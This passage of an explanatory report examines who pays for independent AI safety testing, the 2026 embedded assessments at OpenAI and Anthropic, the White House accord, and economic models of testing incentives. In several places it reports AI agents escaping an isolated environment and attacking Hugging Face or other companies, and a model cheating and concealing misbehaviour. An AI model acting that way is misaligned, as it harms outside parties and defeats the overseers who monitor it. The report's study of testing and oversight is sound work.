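# Developer-paid fees for independent AI safety testing, and whether they create a market for third-party audits

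## Who tests AI models from outside, and who pays them?

In third-party testing of AI, outside organisations examine a developer's models or safety practices. A developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The outside organisations are called testers, whether or not anyone pays them, and they include nonprofits with a few dozen staff, start-ups, a global consulting firm and government institutes. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons, and for unsafe behaviour, such as lying to users or breaking out of a restricted computer environment.

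Outside testing of AI models is new and mostly voluntary. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of its unfinished models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Testing remained a specialist concern until July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models and data. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

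Nobody had settled who would pay for outside testing. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

The economic idea of external harm helps explain why it matters who pays for testing. External harm is damage that falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and that the developer does not fully pay for. For instance, a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an AI model may never have dealt with the company that trained the model.

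Safety testing is a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. When a tester finds no problems, the developer cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the test was shallow. A member of the public who reads the summary is even less able to tell.

### Safety tests and audits

A safety test examines what a model can do or tends to do, to find dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. According to NPR, researchers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a security hole, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it cheats when a task is hard. A model fails if the test finds a fault that the developer has to fix or explain. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that testing leads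 to fixes, and fixes lead to more testing, before the developer decides whether to release the model.

One example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, and it later became an independent nonprofit, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, both fairly openly. It based this finding partly on its own observations and partly on incidents that OpenAI had recorded internally and shared with it.

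METR read the result as mildly good news because if OpenAI's monitoring caught these faults and OpenAI reported them, the company would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. An obvious weakness in this argument is that visible faults are the easiest to catch. The argument also depends on OpenAI's willingness to share its incident records, so a tester with access only to the finished model could not have made it.

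An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The auditor examines the company's reasoning and conduct as well as its model's behaviour. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of AI systems that automate AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

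That review resembles an audit, except that a financial auditor compares accounts with published accounting rules. Nobody has written equivalent rules for AI safety, so METR judged Anthropic's argument by its own sense of good reasoning. Most of what people now call auditing in this field also lacks published rules.

Tests and audits also happen at different points in a model's life. Testers can start during training, using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside testers of its model o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. It named the testers as the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Testers can also start after release, without the developer's help, as METR did with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek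 and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen.

Reviews of a company's claims come out after the company's own documents. For example, METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared in October and November, according to METR's list of updates.

Testing models only just before release is too late to cover developers' internal use of them, which starts long before they are sold. METR made this argument in January 2025, and the Hugging Face attack strengthened it, because the agents escaped from OpenAI's own systems without any customer's involvement. This has led to interest in embedded assessment, in which outside staff test models while working inside the developer's premises and systems for weeks or months. They can observe a model during training and see how the company uses it.

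Even well-placed testers work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that test results are hard to generalize to other settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that tests become less accurate as their subject expands from a single model to a system of many agents, because each addition brings new sources of variation.

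### What a tester needs to see

Access is whatever a developer lets a tester see and use: models, internal documents, training data, staff, computing power and time. To test a model's hacking skill, a tester may need little more than the ability to send it tasks and read its output. To judge whether the model deceives its developer, the tester needs more, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. To check a developer's claims about its monitoring, the tester also needs the monitoring records and conversations with the people who keep them.

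In October 2026, METR wrote that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this access includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

Outside testers also need enough time, as the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood, carried it out. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. There were so many records that the three delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was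 often wrong or overconfident. The inquiry still produced the fullest outside account of the attack, but its conclusions rest on records that no human had time to read in full.

### Cash, computing power, access and other people's money

A tester can receive cash, free computing power or access from the developer whose model it examines. It can also receive income from other sources, such as charities, investors or governments. Free computing power usually comes as tokens, the units of text by which developers meter and bill the use of their models. It is strictly a part of access, but it should be counted separately because it has a market price. A developer-paid fee is money that a developer pays for testing of its own models, either directly to the tester or through a third body.

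Testers that decline developers' money still accept some non-cash support, and METR is the clearest example. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for its model evaluations, risk assessments or reviews of developers' reports, but acknowledges receiving access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR says in *Featured Research* that the same rule applies to its Hugging Face inquiry, and CNBC also reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. The inquiry, the best-known outside investigation of 2026, was therefore not an example of developer-paid testing, although OpenAI controlled the premises, records and schedule.

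METR relies on donors and refuses developers' money. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a philanthropic collective housed at TED, committed about $38 million jointly to METR and the research institute RAND for methods of testing AI systems before release, according to RAND (2024). Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR responds that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

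Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, receiving computing power but no fee. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, has received some of its money from taxpayers. Its account of its early work reports a contract with the UK government's institute to develop tests for deception. Before launch, it also tested an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a more recent test of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, with access to pre-release checkpoints. None of these accounts establishes whether OpenAI paid for either test.

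Vals AI and Goodfire are companies, so their investors expect a return. Vals AI builds benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure how models perform in particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and CNBC reports that its staff grew from eight to roughly thirty within the year. A company in this position must eventually find paying customers, and developers are obvious candidates. Goodfire examines models' internal computations, a field called interpretability, and sells a platform for doing so. Developers can use the same tools to improve their products, so testing a model is hard to separate from helping to build it.

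Government testers don't rely on developers' fees, but what they can examine before release still depends mostly on agreement with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a publicly funded government body. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says it gives both continuing access to its systems and values their knowledge of national security.

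Funding has grown quickly from a small base. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. Its contributions in all of 2024 came to $13.6 million, according to the tax filing that CNBC consulted. Comparing the two figures overstates the growth in METR's yearly income, because the commitments may be paid out over several years, whereas the 2024 figure counts money already received.

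Money may no longer be METR's biggest constraint. It employs fewer than fifty full-time staff, and Barnes has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, Business Standard reports. The developers it deals with have thousands of employees and tens of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a critical commentary by the blogger thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduce much of the announcement's text. Transluce has published its own terms.

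The work concerns alignment, which means whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards for cases where it does not.

| Tester | What it examines | What OpenAI opens to it | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including faults that existing tests may have missed | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | A further, broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
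| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; chains of thought; past transcripts; safety documents | Six weeks from early December; one public report; a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
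| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems, for analysis on Goodfire's platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's task comes closest to an audit because OpenAI asks it to assess fixed claims, each of which Apollo could find well or badly supported. The claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests fail to bring out such subversion, that models have never attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. OpenAI says the work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers and is meant to improve safety, which makes it closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny.

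Two of the four organizations have clear positions on payment. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. METR has a standing rule against accepting compensation for its assessments, which would cover this one.

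It remains unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo or Goodfire. OpenAI promises Apollo the tools and computing power it needs, but does not say whether it also pays a fee. ITPro describes what the four agreements cover but gives no payment terms. The Goodfire arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi, who infers this from its purpose, not from any published contract. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

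OpenAI must review and approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Those are ordinary concerns for a company that gives outsiders access to its most valuable code. But OpenAI could also use this power to reject an investigator it finds inconvenient, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell which reason applied. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak with, and may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

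**Redaction.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list each of its requests for access with OpenAI's decision. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes that Transluce and OpenAI's managers cannot resolve.

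Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from asking it to cut a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These clauses protect an auditor's right to publish its conclusions better than its right to publish the evidence. Readers may learn that Apollo found a claim unconvincing without ever seeing the records that led it to that view. The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is a more serious limit, since those models were the main reason for working inside the developer. Transluce will see at least one of them, but the public will hear only about released models.

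### The complaint about access

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Within a day or two of the announcement, critics said OpenAI had not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the most specific criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the testers have very narrow scopes and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell outside testers what the testers have missed.

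That last point became sensitive after OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to thezvi, all three have since criticised the November terms, saying that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They have a stake in the matter, but they know from working at OpenAI what an employee can normally see.

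Others object to what the assessments cover. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the central task of an audit, so by that measure the programme consists of safety tests, with Apollo's work as a partial exception.

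OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that testers can ask to speak with employees outside the approved list, and that there is a process for turning informal information into statements testers can use. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

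The access goes beyond what outside testers have usually had but falls short of an employee's, as Transluce says of its own pilot. The remaining dispute is over whether the first phase is a step towards Altman's promise or a replacement for it. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be the first real evidence, because the two parties have said they intend it to be broader.

### What Anthropic has done about its pledge

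The lack of standards does not fully explain OpenAI's caution, because Anthropic had given one tester much wider access a month earlier, when there were no standards either. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

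Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

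Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside testers. Testers at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, unlike Anthropic's other testers, has the highest level, with employee-like access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's rights after that review.

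The clearest developer-paid fee in the field also comes from Anthropic. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. That averages $200 million a year from each, nearly three times the commitments METR raised in six months. How much of this investment Accenture will receive as fees is not public.

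Anthropic said it paid Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, AFP reports. Its October update also set the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size can take a large fee without depending on it, but a small nonprofit could not. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with their own conditions. They asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies and accept no payment contingent on their findings, but did not ask developers to stop paying evaluators.

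For now, the outside testers that Anthropic pays do not necessarily get more access. METR uses its own funding and has employee-like access. Anthropic pays Accenture, whose arrangement is among those Anthropic described in October as still at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

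## Why would a developer pay for testing that no law requires?

A self-interested developer buys a safety test when the benefits to it outweigh the drawbacks. It benefits by fixing faults before they do damage, earning trust with a good result, and avoiding lawsuits. But it also pays the tester's fee, loses sales while the release is delayed, and risks an embarrassing result. Some testers, such as METR, charge nothing, but the developer still faces the delay and possible embarrassment. If the fee rises with the number of failures, the timing of the test also matters.

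Harm to strangers enters this calculation only if somebody makes the developer pay for it, or rewards the developer for preventing it.

### An example with round numbers

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and releasing it with the fault would cause $1 billion of damage. The developer would bear $50 million of that in repairs, refunds and lost business, and the other $950 million would fall on other people. An outside test would catch the fault half the time, cutting the chance of damage from 10% to 5%. The developer would pay a $2 million fee for the test and lose $8 million in profit from delaying the release, for a total cost of $10 million.

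| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage avoided | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result | Loses $7.5 million | Gains $40 million |

Counting the full $10 million as a loss to society is a simplification, since some of the developer's lost sales go to rivals, while customers lose something by waiting.

The developer would still decline the test if the fee were waived, because the delay alone costs more than the test saves. Some other benefit, such as customers' trust or political goodwill, would have to be worth at least $7.5 million.

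### Liability, up to a limit

If courts made the developer pay for all the damage, the test would save it $50 million on average, so it would buy the test. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. Someone whose assets fall short of the possible harm takes too little care, because other people bear the rest of the loss. If the developer in the example owns $100 million, the test saves it only $5 million on average, so it still declines. Liability would make the test worthwhile only if the developer had more than $200 million to lose.

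Leading developers have far more than that, so the limit matters mainly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer can pay $100 billion. A test that halves the chance saves society $500 million on average but saves the developer only $5 million. If the test costs $10 million, the developer will turn it down, even though it is worth fifty times its price to society. A high stock market valuation gives victims little security, because the accident that harmed them would probably also destroy much of the company's value.

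Liability also has smaller weaknesses as an incentive to test. Victims may struggle to trace the damage to a particular model or to show that its developer was careless. A test report can help them by showing what the developer knew before release, which could discourage testing. But a court might also hold the lack of a test against the developer, so it is unclear whether liability makes developers more or less willing to test.

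More liability is not always better, though. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a company that can release an AI system now or first test it privately for one period. A safe system earns the company a profit of 1 per period and gives consumers a benefit C. An unsafe system causes harm D, and the company pays L of that amount and then withdraws the system. The test sometimes misses an unsafe system but never flags a safe one.

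To see how the model works, suppose the system has a 30% chance of being unsafe and the test catches 80% of unsafe systems. Let consumers gain as much as the company (C = 1), let the harm be 10, and count both periods equally. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Society | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Company with liability of 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Company with liability of 5 | −0.10 | 0.40 |

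With liability of 2, the company releases at once, although testing first would be better for society. Raising liability to 5 leads it to make the best choice for society. Choi and colleagues show that the right level is L = D/(1 + C), which here is half the harm. A company that paid for all the harm but collected only half the benefit would be too cautious.

### How competition raises the cost of delay

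Choi and colleagues then add a second company. If one company releases first and its system proves safe, that company keeps more than half the market after the other releases its own. The two systems also tend to share dangers, because developers build on similar techniques.

Suppose a test catches every unsafe system, and releasing immediately would lose money on average in the first period. Together, the companies would earn most if both waited and tested. Each could still gain by releasing first, and that gain equals the chance that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share that an early release secures. If the gain exceeds the expected loss from early release, both companies release immediately, which the paper calls a race to the bottom.

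Suppose each system has a 50% chance of being unsafe, the expected loss from early release is 0.1, and the first company to release keeps 80% of the market, 30 points more than an equal share. If the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that both are safe is 50%. The expected gain from releasing first is then 0.15, which exceeds the loss, so both companies race. If the risks are unrelated, the chance is 25% and the gain falls to 0.075, less than the loss. Each company then releases early only if it expects its rival to, because two early releasers split the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

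When tests are weak and the systems are very similar, competition may instead lead a company to hold back and see whether its rival's release goes wrong. Across the cases in the paper, as the chance of danger rises, companies go from racing to this kind of free-riding, and finally none of them wants to release early.

In this model, companies may leave a perfect, free test unused because they would lose market share by waiting. Cheaper outside testing would not solve that problem, but a rule that made all rivals wait would. However, the paper does not study companies buying outside tests, and it leaves spending on safety for future work. It also assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system stops the harm, which would be untrue if somebody had already copied the system.

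### Does silence count as bad news?

A developer might pay for a test for the sake of its reputation, even if neither liability nor its own losses justify one. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave reasons to expect companies to reveal their quality without a law requiring it.

Suppose there are ten developers, one at each safety grade from 1 to 10. Each knows its grade and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay more for higher grades. If all ten stay silent, buyers assume the average grade, 5.5, so the developers graded 6 and above publish. Buyers then assume that a silent developer is graded between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so those graded 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the developer graded 1 is silent, because it has nothing to gain from publishing. If this argument held for AI safety, developers would pay for tests to avoid looking like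 the worst.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a result. If developers can test in secret, buyers can't tell whether a silent developer got a bad result or never ran a test. A developer can also commission several tests and publish only the most flattering result. Contracts can make silence even less informative. OpenAI's November terms prevent Transluce from publishing results about models used only internally, so readers can't conclude anything from the absence of those results.

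Sometimes a developer doesn't know what its own models have done. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that Anthropic reviewed its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, undetected at the time. Before that review, customers could not have inferred anything from Anthropic's silence. Freedman and Hadfield want Congress to create licensed verifiers, and they argue that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to report them. Their argument is more persuasive for Anthropic than for OpenAI, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity.

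Buyers must also be able to interpret the results, which is hard with a credence good and harder when the criteria are secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government was withholding the rules that followed. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A customer who hears that a model went through this review cannot tell what the review required.

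Even buyers who understand the results may not care about the relevant risks, and disclosure rewards developers only for the kinds of safety their customers value. A bank, for example, wants to know whether an AI agent will leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that cannot help a stranger design a biological weapon.

### What a profit-seeking certifier reveals

Developers may need a certifier to prove their grades. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed how much a profit-maximising certifier would reveal and found that a monopolist may reveal very little.

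In the example of the ten developers, the certifier earns 80% more by certifying everyone who pays than by publishing exact grades, even though the certificate then conveys no information about quality. Suppose buyers assign the lowest grade, 1, to any developer without a certificate. If everyone who pays gets a certificate, buyers value certified developers at the average grade, 5.5. Each developer will then pay up to 4.5, and the certifier collects 45 in total. If the certifier published exact grades instead, the most profitable flat fee would be 5. Only the five developers graded 6 and above would gain enough to pay it, for a total of 25.

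Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. AI testing has few suppliers, so the monopoly result is worrying, but the best-known testers are nonprofits that do not aim to maximise profit. His analysis fits commercial certifiers better, which have begun to appear in the market for business software.

### Business customers

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of developers. According to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Brundage expected that large companies buying AI models might demand audits to check that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. The clearest evidence for this prediction so far comes from companies that sell AI agents to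 other businesses.

These companies can seek certification under AIUC-1, a standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced its certification in May 2026 and presented it as independent assurance for customers. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor, carried out the assessment. The accounting body AICPA has since partnered with AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, to offer the certification alongside SOC 2 examinations, an established type of security review. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the joint offering includes technical testing of agents and quarterly retests. She runs Schellman, so she has a commercial interest in the offering's success.

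Zeltser, who writes about security certifications, considers requests from buyers the clearest reason for a vendor to obtain AIUC-1. He warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly retest. Customers are paying for real tests of whether an agent resists attack and protects their data. But Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the "Safety" and "Society" domains, which, judging by their names, come closest to addressing external harm.

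Accountants see a growing market. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report that found many firms already offer AI services, from risk assessments to tests of whether a system meets specific criteria. The report also called the profession ideally placed to meet demand, a claim that warrants some caution. Neither this work nor Fieldguide's certificate shows that customers have made a developer such as OpenAI or Google pay for tests of catastrophic risks.

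### Investors and insurers

Brundage told Kahn that investors might also require audits, given the billions they are putting into AI companies. He added that if OpenAI or Anthropic went public and an accident then hurt the share price, a company that had not hired auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the financial regulator. But investors were already putting in billions when he said this, and he gave no example of one who had made an audit a condition of investing.

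Shareholders can lose no more than their investment, so they discount catastrophes much as the company does, and they share in the profits of an early release. They have good reason to want tests for faults that would drive away customers, but less reason to delay a launch to prevent harm to others.

Insurers seem more promising, because they lose money when the policyholder causes damage. Brundage suggested that an insurer could require an audit before covering a developer or a business that depends on AI. He said he had had many conversations with insurers. He also said that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, had donated to AVERI, a think tank, because it saw audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it was writing. This is an early form of insurance tied to audits, but the donation is weak evidence that insurers will refuse to cover unaudited developers.

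Freedman and Hadfield say a market in insurance against catastrophic AI risks is hard to develop because insurers lack a trusted outside basis for judging those risks. Insurers need credible audits before they can offer cover, but developers have little reason to buy audits until insurers ask for them.

An insurer that can't judge a risk can also exclude it from the policy, which is cheaper than studying it. An exclusion removes the insurer's reason to demand a test, although business customers might then ask for one because they would bear the loss. Even without an exclusion, an insurer saves nothing by preventing losses above the policy limit. If it covers the developer in the first example for up to $100 million, a test that prevents a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage saves the insurer at most $5 million on average, just as it would save a developer that owns only $100 million. Some insurers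 may eventually pay testers themselves, but only to prevent losses they cover.

### The White House accord

The strongest push for outside testing in 2026 came from politics. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, but signing may still benefit a developer if it builds goodwill or postpones stricter rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text, presents the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation. The signatories left open the option of making its steps law later.

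Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

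The outside assessor's task is narrow, and a control that works as intended can still be too weak to prevent serious harm. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, leaving the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

Desai makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from formal qualifications for assessors, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined. A developer that wants political credit at the lowest cost has a strong incentive to choose a narrow assessment.

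After officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will aim to meet by then to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it sets the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

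The promise to hire an auditor is the closest developers have come, without a legal duty, to a general commitment to pay for outside scrutiny. But fewer developers may end up paying than the promise implies. OpenAI linked its November programme to the accord, and at least two of the testers in that programme work without a fee. If unpaid assessments count, a developer can meet its commitment while donors cover the testers' salaries.

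## Do developers test earlier if a model with fewer failures is cheaper to test?

Under a failure-dependent fee, a developer pays an outside tester more if the tester finds more failures, or if those failures require more retesting. The developer therefore has a reason to find and fix failures before the tester starts.

In its simplest form, the bill is F + c × n, where F is a fixed charge, c is the fee per failure, and n is the number of failures the tester finds.

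Suppose the fixed fee F is $500,000, the charge per failure c is $20,000, and the tester would find 60 failures. The bill is $1.7 million. If the developer first spends $400,000 on its own early test, which removes 40 of those failures, the outside bill drops to $900,000. The developer then spends $1.3 million in total and saves $400,000.

The early test saves money if c is above $10,000, because at $10,000 per failure, removing 40 failures saves exactly what the test costs. At $20,000 per failure, the test has to remove at least 20 failures that the tester would otherwise have found to break even. Removing a failure that the tester would have missed saves no money, however dangerous the failure is.

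The fixed charge does not affect this choice, because the developer pays it either way. If the tester charged $1.1 million plus $10,000 per failure, it would still collect $1.7 million for 60 failures, but the developer would no longer gain by testing early.

The developer also doesn't know how many failures its model has when it decides whether to test early. A developer that overrates its model expects few failures and sees little point in testing early, although it may need an early test more than its rivals do.

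### Delay can cost more than the fee

The example so far leaves out the sales the developer loses while it repairs failures and waits for retests. Suppose each day of delay costs $2 million, which is more than the whole $1.7 million bill, and having 40 fewer failures to repair brings the release forward by three days. The early test then saves $6 million in delay and only $800,000 in fees.

This developer has a strong reason to test early whatever the tester charges. The fee would matter as much as the delay only if the tester charged $150,000 per failure, which would raise the original bill to $9.5 million.

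Delay can also discourage early testing, because postponing the release by a day to run the early test costs the developer more than twice what the test saves in fees. Early testing saves the three days at the end only if the developer has to fix its failures before release. If it can release a model with known faults, finding them late may not delay the release.

Smaller developers have more reason to care about the fee. In this example, the saving in fees outweighs three days of delay if each day costs the developer less than about $267,000, or roughly $100 million a year. But a very small developer may not be able to afford the test. If a day of delay costs it $10,000, its model brings in less than $4 million a year, and a $1.7 million bill would take almost half of that. Testing a small model should cost less, but many small developers would still refuse an optional test at these prices.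 The fee is most likely to change the behaviour of medium-sized developers, which can afford outside testing but are still sensitive to its cost.

When testing is voluntary, a fee that rises with the number of failures also discourages the developers that most need testing. A developer that suspects its model has many failures expects a larger bill, so it saves more by not hiring a tester.

### Failures found and failures present

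The number of failures a tester finds depends on how many the model has and what share of them the tester can find. Reducing either one lowers the fee, but the case for this fee rests on the assumption that a model has fewer failures if the tester finds fewer.

Suppose the model in the example has 100 failures, and the tester would find 60 of them. The developer can run the early test or restrict the tester's access so that the tester finds only 20. In every case, the developer fixes all the failures it learns about.

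| | No early test | Early test | Narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the model at first | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the early test removes | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Failures the outside tester finds | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer's total cost | $1.7 million | $1.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Failures left at release | 40 | 40 | 80 |

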